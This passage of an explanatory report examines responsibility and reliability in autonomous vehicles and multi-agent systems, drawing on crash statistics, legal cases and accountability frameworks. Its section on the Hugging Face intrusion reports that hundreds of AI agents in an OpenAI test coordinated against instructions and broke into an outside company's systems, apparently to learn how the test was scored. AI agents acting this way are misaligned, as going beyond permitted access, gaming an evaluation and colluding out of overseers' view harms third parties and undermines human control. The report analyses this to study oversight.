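| Rear car always brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 12.8 m |

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must start braking at b or more within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. Since the gap was safe a moment earlier, this braking is enough to prevent a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so the rear car never hits the front car as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

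A driver or car that breaks these rules is responsible for the crash that follows. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and fault depends on which of these gaps became unsafe last. If one car was following the other in a lane, the lengthwise gap became unsafe last, so the rear car had to brake. If they were in neighbouring lanes, the sideways gap became unsafe last, so the car moving across had to stop doing so. A driver who cuts in sharply is therefore at fault even if the other car hits them from behind.

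Drivers must also avoid a crash that someone else is about to cause, if they can do so without causing another. A driver with a green light, for example, has priority but may not hit a car stuck in the junction.

The calculations stay manageable in traffic because a car checks each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit, so 20 vehicles require only 20 checks. This works only if the rules never require contradictory actions. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one car and brake for another.

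### What the driving rules assume

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions can happen if all road users follow the rules. Like an assume-guarantee contract, the proof no longer applies once an assumption fails. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 8, a rear car that kept exactly 40.4 metres away may hit it. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this risk, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that it would also prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to choose the assumed values, because these values determine what drivers may expect of one another.

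IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard for automated driving, calls for developers to state their assumptions about other road users explicitly. It lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must consider, such as how hard the car in front may brake. It does not set values for these assumptions or require developers to use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

Some crashes have no clear culprit under the rules. Suppose a red car swerves at the last moment around a stationary blue car, and a yellow car following it hits the blue car. The yellow car could reasonably assume that the red car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The red car broke the rules but was not in the collision, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can blame it. By the "but for" test, the red car's driving was a cause, since the yellow car would have stopped behind the red car if the red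 car had braked in time.

A car can also crash often without being at fault. Under RSS, a car is not responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps into the road against a red light, too close for the car to stop, but a city's injury count would still include any resulting injury. If people habitually ignored the light at a certain crossing, a record of only the crashes that were the car's fault would not show the problem. Similarly, a count of robot A's rule violations would not show that nurses had learned to step in front of it.

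The proof also assumes that the car correctly perceives its surroundings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate perception to a standard of one death in a billion hours, if at least two independent subsystems detect each object. By the 3/λ rule, a subsystem that makes no dangerous errors in 100,000 hours has an error rate below 3 per 100,000 hours. Two independent subsystems would then fail together less than once in a billion hours. But if 1% of one subsystem's errors coincided with errors in the other, joint failures could be more than 300 times as frequent, and 100,000 hours would no longer be enough.

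Other researchers have checked parts of the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof of the rules for following another car, then converts the model into code and tests it in simulation. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that the original rules are not written in formal logic, so their logical consequences cannot be derived, and restates them as obligations and permissions. Recordings of ordinary driving are needed to measure how often real drivers brake harder than the model allows, since neither a proof nor a simulation can show this. Researchers listed in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) have used such recordings to calibrate the model.

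### A role model, step by step

RSS covers what a car does on the road, but not who trained its software or who has to clean its cameras. Researchers at the University of York have developed a way to map such tasks. It starts from a formula by Porter and colleagues, "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system, and anyone using the formula has to state which sense of "responsible" they mean. Porter and colleagues apply it to a fatal collision between an autonomous ship and a crewed vessel. Salt had degraded the autonomous ship's sensors, and omissions by several actors contributed to the collision. Investigators can divide the question of who was responsible into who had the task of maintaining the sensors, whose omission was a cause, and who is liable.

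Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, turn the formula into a method for finding gaps in a system's duties. They illustrate it with a program they are developing, which predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A clinician sees the prediction during a consultation and can reject it.

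The team begins with the people and systems involved in the consultation. The program generates a prediction and an explanation, the clinician uses them to decide on treatment, and the patient answers questions.

The team then works backwards to the program's development. The developer trains and tests the program using software tools from several suppliers and a database that staff at many clinics have maintained over the years. One public body approves medical devices, and another publishes the clinical guidelines that helped the developer define high and low risk.

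Next, the team draws a diagram of these actors, their tasks and what they produce. Arrows show who has each task, who uses its results and who is subordinate to whom. The diagram already shows that nobody has the task of defining good practice in AI development, a gap that arose because there was no established guidance for AI medical devices.

The team then goes through the tasks with a list of guidewords, a technique that chemical engineers use to find hazards. A task may be insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated or in conflict with another, missing, badly timed, or incorrect. For each combination that seems possible, the team asks who would be affected and what would prevent harm. These are some of the results:

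| Task | Guideword | Possible problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers write software tools | Insufficient | Unknown bugs affect predictions | Assess the tools |
| Clinic staff maintain the database | Insufficient | Gaps in the data make predictions worse for some patients | Check the data and compensate where possible |
| Developer trains and tests the program | Conflict | A wrong prediction affects the clinician's decision | Use the explanation, follow patients over time, put clinical expertise first |
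| Clinician decides on treatment | Incorrect | The patient gets the wrong treatment | Talk to the patient, use the explanation, put clinical expertise first |

Finally, the team adds the remedies to the diagram as new tasks and assigns each one to an actor. The developer, for example, has to check the training data. The team can also trace a possible failure through the diagram, from gaps in the database to a poor prediction to the wrong treatment. If the developer had skipped the data check, they would be morally responsible for the poor training, but people would probably hold the clinician accountable for the treatment.

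For four of the seven problems in the published extract, the remedy relies at least partly on clinical expertise. Ryan and colleagues worry that this will overload clinicians, lengthen consultations and turn clinicians into "liability sinks", people who absorb the blame for outputs they did not create and may not understand. It also weakens the protection, because a single rushed consultation could disable the clinician's check on all four problems. A designer would therefore be wrong to count these checks as independent safeguards.

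### From role models to assurance cases

Ryan and colleagues plan to build their models into a framework for assurance cases. An assurance case for the hospital might include the claim that a porter takes over within five minutes whenever a robot stops. The hospital could test this claim with drills. By the 3/λ rule, about 60 consecutive drills without a late response would show with 95% confidence that the porter is late less than 5% of the time.

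An assurance case can also become evidence in court. According to Ryan and colleagues, it may help show what people's duties were and whether they carried them out, and people who evidently followed good practice can argue that they should not be liable. This gives engineers a good reason to record their work, but it may also tempt a manufacturer to define its own tasks narrowly and leave the rest to the operator. Someone other than the manufacturer should therefore review the division of tasks.

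There is still little evidence that role modelling works. Ryan and colleagues report that it uncovered missing tasks in their own project, and experts have reviewed the method. They also applied it to the fatal 2018 crash of a test car in Tempe, Arizona, but they already knew the investigators' findings, so this does not show that the method would have revealed the problems before the crash. They suggest checking the diabetes model against a real incident if one occurs.

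Researchers could test role models without waiting for an incident. They could give several teams the same description of a system with ten deliberate gaps in its duties, have half of the teams use role models and the other half use an ordinary hazard review, and compare how many gaps each half finds. This would show whether role models help teams find missing duties, but not whether filling the gaps makes a system fail less often.

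### Failure reports between software agents

A model of roles helps people plan, but when something fails during operation, someone who can deal with it has to find out. In *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2021) design organisations of software agents to meet this need. When an agent fails and cannot fix the problem itself, another agent that could fix it may not know about it.

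Cranefield and Oren explain that, for a given task, an agreement names the agent that must give an account and the agent that may ask for one. The agreement also sets out when that agent may ask and what form the account should take. An account is a sequence of events. Engineers divide a large task into smaller ones, and the agent in charge of the large task builds its account from those of the agents below it. The engineers then add recovery plans that start when a certain kind of account arrives.

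In the hospital, the dispatch program might have the right to an account from robot A whenever A is five minutes late. A reports that it called the lift at 14:02 and that the door has not opened. The dispatch program asks the lift's controller, which reports that robot B is standing inside. Neither the program nor A can move B, so the recovery plan sends both reports to a porter who can. Without the reports, the porter might have taken a new battery to A instead of moving B.

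Suppose 20 rounds in 1,000 stall, and a porter could rescue 15 of them. If reports reach the porter in time for 90% of those 15, 6.5 rounds in 1,000 still fail. But the reports may fail for the same reason as the robots. A network outage, for example, could stop several robots and also keep the porter from finding out, so the reports should have their own channel.

In related work by Baldoni's group, an agent is accountable only for goals that it has explicitly accepted. Before accepting a goal, it can state the resources it will need. If it asks for too little and the organisation provides what it asked for, the agent is accountable for having declared an impossible goal possible. This rule would suit the hospital's three firms because it makes them reveal what their robots depend on. But it also encourages each firm to demand every resource it can think of, and a promise with too many conditions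 is of little use to the hospital.

Baldoni and colleagues show formally that a workflow can withstand a disturbance if it includes a strategy for handling an account of that disturbance. They have also built the design into JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems. *Robust JaCaMo Applications via Exceptions and Accountability* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it alongside exception handling, a standard way for programs to deal with errors. One possible advantage of accountability over exception handling is that another agent can demand an account even if the agent that failed has not noticed anything wrong. But with either method, engineers have to foresee the disturbance to write a recovery plan for it.

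### Agents that question one another

Cranefield and Oren think Baldoni's approach is practical for agents that engineers have designed to be fairly similar and to share a view of the task. Agents with different owners may disagree about what the task was or how well it went, so a single report may not be enough. Cranefield and Oren therefore want agents to be able to go through three phases, in which one agent gives an account, the other questions it, and the questioner then reaches a judgment and may order a remedy.

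They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. A supply robot reroutes to make way for a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that was not on its map, and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it did not request a new map. It answers that its rules allow this only if the existing map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and orders the mapping drones to fly more often, postponing their maintenance. A few days later, several drones stop working because they missed maintenance. A supervisor investigates and introduces a rule that operators must consult a technician before reducing maintenance.

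The questions reveal a bad rule that the supply robot had followed correctly, which a search for a faulty component would probably have missed. However, the operator's remedy causes the next failure. Accountability improves reliability only if the person or agent judging can predict the remedy's effects. Cranefield and Oren recognise a related danger in human organisations, where each inquiry adds another layer of bureaucracy. They want remedies to target only the agents that need them.

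Agents could also escape accountability by blaming bad luck. Cranefield and Oren compare this problem to that of a city that builds its drains for the worst storm in 20 years. If the worst storm in 100 years floods the streets, the city can defend itself by showing that other cities follow the same standard. For a robot, the equivalent is an operating envelope that everyone accepted beforehand. They leave open how agents should establish best practice and change it.

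They propose a research agenda, including a simulated testbed, rather than a finished system. The agents would begin in a predictable environment with adequate plans and rules. Researchers would then make the environment more complex and change the organisation's goals, to see whether accountability maintains performance. A fair test would also need a comparison group in which a central program reads all the agents' logs and corrects their rules. Without one, an improvement might come from the extra information rather than from agents questioning one another.

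### Naming who answers in law

Private firms must obey the law even if they refuse to join such an organisation. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires official authorisation before a vehicle may drive itself. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* explains that the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to intervene.

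Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes for fleet operators how the Act divides responsibility among several parties. An "authorised self-driving entity" is legally responsible for how the vehicle drives while its self-driving feature is on. Some vehicles also need a "user-in-charge", a person on board who is generally not responsible for the driving while the feature is on but must respond if the vehicle signals them to take control. If nobody on board has to take over, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

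This arrangement prevents the person nearest the controls from automatically taking the blame for the software, but it does not assign every task. In an example from the same article, an automated lorry returns to its depot at night with mud over a sensor and is due to leave again at 5 am. Nobody checks the sensor, and the lorry later fails to detect another vehicle. The self-driving entity is responsible for how the lorry drives, but investigators would also ask why the operator let it leave. A model of roles could help, because the guideword "missing" would prompt the operator to ask who inspects the sensors and who can keep a lorry off the road.

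The Act is not yet fully in operation, and many of its provisions were still not in force in early 2026. In April, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026), the government put regulations before Parliament for permits to run driverless passenger services. In July, it added regulations that reserve words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that misleading advertising can make drivers think they need not watch the road. A user-in-charge who is misled about a duty in this way is unlikely to carry it out.

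The Act's safety standard is also unfinished. In June 2026, the government began consulting on ten draft principles, set out in the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026). They include behaving predictably, interacting safely with other road users and driving autonomously only within the vehicle's design limits. The consultation has closed, but as of October 2026, Parliament still had to approve the final version, and the government expected to consult on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

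The draft principles require a vehicle to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver. They describe behaviour and set no numerical targets, and techUK, a trade association for technology firms, supports this. The approach lets officials judge a manoeuvre in context, but it gives engineers no failure rate from which to calculate how much testing is enough.

In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne criticise the draft principles for not expressly covering data collection, monitoring or resistance to cyberattacks. They also find that the draft concentrates on the period before vehicles go into use, although the government must also use the principles to assess the self-driving fleet each year.

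Wider use of authorised vehicles is not expected before 2027, so there are no results yet to show whether naming responsible parties makes the vehicles more reliable. To divide responsibility after a crash, insurers will need good data on whether the software or a person was driving. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to the vehicle's data among the questions the government has yet to settle.

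## Records and investigations of deployed systems

American regulators already collect some of the data that would help divide responsibility after a crash. California has required companies that test driverless cars to report their crashes since 2014, and the federal government has collected crash reports nationwide since 2021. Safety investigators, courts and the companies have also examined individual failures in detail.

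### Why a count needs mileage

California also collects reports of disengagements, in which a test car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 reports from December 2017 to November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
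| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo, but its rate per mile was seven times as high because it drove far less.

For each company, Pan and colleagues fitted the model

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt),

where exp(α) is the rate at the start and β is the trend. Waymo's β was −0.021, which would have cut its rate by about 40% over two years. The standard error, which measures how far chance might have moved the estimate, was 0.011. The trend was therefore just under two standard errors from zero, so the evidence of improvement was borderline even before any correction.

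The model treats disengagements as independent events, but Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error by √2.03, or about 1.4, which raised it to 0.016. The plausible trends now range from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%, so Waymo's apparent improvement can't be distinguished from no change.

The extra variation may arise because disengagements cluster. For example, roadworks on a single route might cause ten disengagements before the company reroutes its cars, and all ten would reflect the same problem. With twice the expected variation, Waymo's 224 disengagements provide about as much information as 110 independent ones. Changes in the fleet or in the mix of routes could also cause the extra variation, and the correction does not show which explanation is right.

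The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear after the correction. Yet in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another driver had knocked her under it. Regulators fined Cruise for not being fully truthful about the crash, and its owner, General Motors, closed it in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). One crash four years later does not refute the earlier trend, but it shows that we can learn little about rare and severe failures from a disengagement rate.

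A disengagement also usually requires a person to notice a problem and take over. Pan and colleagues point out that the count misses dangerous driving when nobody does. A test driver who paid no attention would therefore record few disengagements, even if the car drove badly.

### The crash figures of 2026

Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with another 186 so far in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Its mileage there rose much faster, from about 5 million driverless miles in 2024 to about 62 million in the following 18 months. Its crash rate therefore fell from nearly 14 per million miles in 2024 to at most 6.5 since then.

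Part of that fall probably comes from a change in the reporting rules. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), used to require reports of even trivial contact. Since June 2025, its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has exempted crashes that only damage property if the damage is below a threshold. Companies still do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far those cars drive.

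A low crash count can mean that cars drive safely or that they drive very little, so it is hard to interpret without mileage. Tesla's robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The total later reached only 18, which Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* attributes to a small and shrinking fleet.

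Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
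| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figures come from police reports. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ within a city. It also raises the figure for injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported.

At the human rate, cars driving 271.3 million miles would have had about 1,023 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 182, or 841 fewer. In a post in September, Waymo concluded that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming at least one injured person in each crash. But 841 is an estimate, so the true number could be lower. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would have had about 514 fewer crashes, or 74% fewer. Waymo acknowledges that the share of unreported crashes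 may differ between cities and that its uncertainty is hard to calculate.

The figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. A count of three could easily occur by chance if the true average were as low as one or as high as eight. If the human rate is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Even 85% is a large reduction, and the estimate of the human rate would have to be very wrong to eliminate it.

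Deaths are harder to assess. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's cars have now driven almost that far, but they have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in Arizona in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and died. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three fatal crashes it describes. The death rate therefore depends on whether a statistician counts all deaths in crashes involving a Waymo or only those a Waymo caused. Waymo's cars also drove those miles with many versions of the software.

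### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study covered crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records, which described only 977 separate incidents. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, were not crashes or involved a car under manual control, and two with too little information. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they did not. They counted 159 crashes as reportable, including 79 that they judged only "maybe" reportable. Of these, 64 involved a driverless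 Waymo.

Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%. This is very close to Waymo's own figure, although the two groups handled unreported crashes differently. Waymo added estimated human crashes to the police records, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed minor robotaxi crashes.

The two analyses agree less closely than they appear to, because they use different human benchmarks. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The benchmarks cover different years, and Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and for driving in busy districts, while Teoh and colleagues take the average for the whole urban area. Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers by both methods, but the size of the reduction in a particular city depends heavily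 on the benchmark. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found no reduction, though they had too few crashes there for a firm conclusion.

Robotaxis' injury figures are also lower because the cars often travel empty and on roads with low speed limits. Of the 64 cars in reportable crashes, 31 had nobody inside. Nearly half of the crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not correct for speed limits because they had no mileage data for each limit.

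The human drivers in these comparisons include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes Phil Koopman's stricter standard, which compares robotaxis with a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the situation. Britain's draft safety principles use the same phrase. The choice of standard affects how to judge the case of a Waymo that hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. By Koopman's standard, a fast reaction would not be enough if the car had approached a chaotic school drop-off with too little caution.

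Journalists disagree about what this evidence shows. Bloomberg answers "We Don't Know" in its headline on the safety of autonomous vehicles, while The Argument published a reply titled *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. The headlines conflict less than they seem to, because one is about autonomous vehicles in general and the other is about Waymo. Other companies do not publish the mileage needed for a comparison. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the roads where they have driven so far.

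### What other drivers do

Waymo's safety gains are smallest in crashes where avoiding a collision depends most on the driver behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often, a difference that could be due to chance. In Waymo's own figures, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

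Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driver behind would usually be at fault in a rear-end collision. But the descriptions come from Waymo's own reports to NHTSA, and it is hard to tell from them whether the Waymo braked in a way the driver behind could not have expected.

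When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for motorways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to get round it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The stopped car was a cause of the crash by the "but for" test. However, Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, so it omits this one if nothing did.

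Waymo has a fair reason for this rule, since police records also leave out human drivers who cause a crash without being hit. But the rule favors a machine whose typical mistake is to stop in the wrong place. If robotaxis do this more often than people do, some of the resulting crashes will involve only other vehicles and won't be counted in the rate.

Passengers' actions also affect the crash record. NHTSA staff sorted 1,493 crashes by type in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026). In sideswipes between an automated car and another vehicle going the same way, the automated car was the one struck 94% of the time. In two of the examples, a rider opened a door into the path of a passing vehicle. The car made no driving error, but a human taxi driver might have told the rider to wait. Somebody now has to decide whether the rider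 is responsible for checking for traffic or the robotaxi company is responsible for keeping the rider from opening the door too soon, for instance by locking it until the road is clear.

Other failures cause no crash. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin whose red lights were flashing. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions. According to *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in the online incident registry The Machine Record, most of the incidents reported to NHTSA happened after the date on which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. NHTSA then asked whether the fix had worked. A crash rate would not have revealed the problem before or after the fix.

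### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report the following year. The board looks for the causes of accidents and ways to prevent them, but does not decide who is legally liable.

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and changed its prediction of her path each time. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing. The only person in the car, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was looking at her phone.

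The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second and was some 110 metres from the woman when it detected her. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, it would have stopped in 50 metres. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. The death therefore required two failures, one by the software and one by the operator, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1 in Chockler and Halpern's model.

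The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it faulted Uber as well. The company had assessed the risks poorly and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown what operators were doing. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and mentioned the woman's decision to cross where she did.

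The operator had a duty to watch the road, and Uber had a duty to make sure that operators did so. On van de Poel and Sand's account, Uber's duty means checking from time to time that the arrangement still works. Uber had the recordings, so it could have known that the arrangement was not working. The criminal courts dealt only with the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Prosecutors had earlier decided there was no basis for charging the company.

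Ryan and colleagues later used this crash to illustrate role modelling. The NTSB's findings support their concern with missing tasks, because nobody at Uber was effectively checking on the operator who supervised the car. But a second operator or a working alarm for inattention is also ordinary redundancy. The crash gives designers a reason to think about duties, but it does not show that they need a new formal method to do so.

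### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit a large part of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped in the road, some at busy junctions, and the company suspended its service.

According to Waymo's account, published a few days later, its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests arrived together that answers came late. The cars added to the congestion while they waited.

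Such a system can fail quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and the remote staff can answer 200 requests an hour, twice the 100 they normally receive. If a power cut makes every car ask once an hour, 800 requests are still unanswered at the end of the first hour, and a new request has four hours of work ahead of it.

This looks like a common-cause failure. The cars were on different streets, but the same thing made them uncertain, and they relied on the same source of help. As with the hospital's robots, separate records of each car on ordinary days would not have revealed the problem. The explanation remains somewhat uncertain because it comes from the company, which did not say how many of the stopped cars were waiting for an answer.

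The power company was responsible for the electricity. But power cuts are foreseeable in a city, and only Waymo could have prepared its cars for one. Waymo could have hired more staff, let cars proceed without confirmation, or taken them off the road as soon as requests began to pile up. Each car could detect the dark traffic signals around it but had no information that the whole district had lost power. Waymo said it would give its cars this information so that they could cross intersections more decisively.

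That remedy improves the supply of information and changes who decides. It required no calculation of anyone's degree of responsibility, but someone had to ask what happens when the human who is supposed to help cannot. Yazdanpanah and colleagues want designers to ask this question about shared control.

Crash statistics would not have been useful for predicting this failure, because a stationary car seldom injures anyone. A fleet can have a very low crash rate on a day when it fails to carry its passengers. The federal data would not help much either. Teoh and colleagues note that the data do not distinguish between a remote worker who drives the car and one who only advises it.

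### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend were standing beside, killing her and badly injuring him.

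The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on other roads. Tesla replied that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla.

The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, making the company's share about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, so the percentages and the total may change.

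Unlike degrees of responsibility in a causal model, a jury's percentages have to add up to 100, because they are used to divide the damages. If the crash would have been prevented either by an attentive driver or by Tesla blocking Autopilot on that road, the driver and Tesla each have a degree of 1. If Tesla was right that nothing about the car made a difference, the driver has 1 and Tesla has 0. The jury's figure of 33% matches neither answer. It reflects a judgment about how badly each side behaved as well as what each caused.

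The driver admitted that he should have been watching, and he was the only one who could have braked in the last seconds. But Tesla knew which roads it had meant Autopilot for, and years earlier it could have limited the system to those roads in every car. As with the nurses and robot A, the machine's good behaviour helps to create the danger, because a driver who sees the car steer itself correctly every day may learn to trust it in places where he should not.

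The jury blamed the driver more than Tesla, which is consistent with the experiments by Awad and colleagues. One verdict is weak support for their finding, especially since the driver had made an obvious mistake and Tesla disputed that it had made one. The punitive damages suggest that jurors do not always react as mildly to a manufacturer's faults as Awad and colleagues feared.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

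Between 11 and 13 July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI states that on 20 July it found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them.

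METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test joined the attack. The agents should have been working separately, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

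The agents directly caused the intrusion, but each bears very little responsibility under a causal model. If any one of the 700 would have been enough, one agent's choice would have mattered only if the other 699 had not attacked, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/700. OpenAI has a degree of 1 because it could have prevented the attack by not running the test or by stopping it in time. Penalties proportional to these degrees would hardly affect any agent, which is the problem of shared blame on a much larger scale.

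About 500 agents did not join the attack, but this did not protect Hugging Face, because the other 700 were enough to carry it out. In a group like this, good behavior by many agents helps little unless someone who can stop the rest finds out in time.

OpenAI was in that position, since it ran the test, controlled the agents and had the duty to keep them inside the test. Hugging Face could defend its systems and warn others, but it could not switch off another company's agents. For several days, Hugging Face knew about the break-in while OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, had not yet connected the attack with its own test. An alarm that reached OpenAI's staff during the test would have let them make that connection sooner, and an agreed way for victims to report attacks by unknown agents might have done so too.

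Pan and colleagues treat incidents of this kind as reliability failures because the agents acted outside the conditions specified for the test. They also see weak oversight of the test as part of the failure. As remedies, they again propose external controls, such as isolation and a kill switch.

The event is hard to turn into a rate. The failure rate was 700 in 1,200, or 58%, if we count agents, but one in an unknown number if we count tests. Neither figure is wrong, but the agents were in contact with one another, so their 700 decisions were far from independent.

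### Who could act and who knew

The four cases involve very different machines, but the answers have something in common.

| Case | Who or what caused it | Who could have prevented it | Who had the duty | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The software and the distracted operator | The operator in the last seconds, Uber long before | The operator to watch the road, Uber to supervise her | Uber had recordings but rarely checked them |
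| Power cut | Dark traffic lights and late answers | Waymo | Waymo, for its cars | Each car detected only the signals near it |
| *Benavides* | The driver and, according to the jury, Tesla | The driver at the time, Tesla years before | The driver to watch the road, Tesla to sell a safe product | Tesla knew which roads Autopilot was meant for |
| Hugging Face | About 700 agents in OpenAI's test | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI knew its source |

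In each case, an organisation could have acted earlier than the person or machine closest to the harm. It either had the relevant information and did not use it, or had no arrangement for getting it in time. If this pattern holds generally, designers would do better to identify who can act early than to look for the last agent that could have acted.

But four well-known failures are not enough to show that the pattern is general. Investigators studied these cases because something had gone badly wrong, and they tend to find organisational faults wherever they look for them. Other test teams may have supervised a single distracted driver just as loosely and never had a crash. Researchers would need more than the NTSB's report on one crash to find out whether Uber's second operator would have made a difference. They would need to know how many hours cars drove with one operator and with two,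 and how often the operators looked away.

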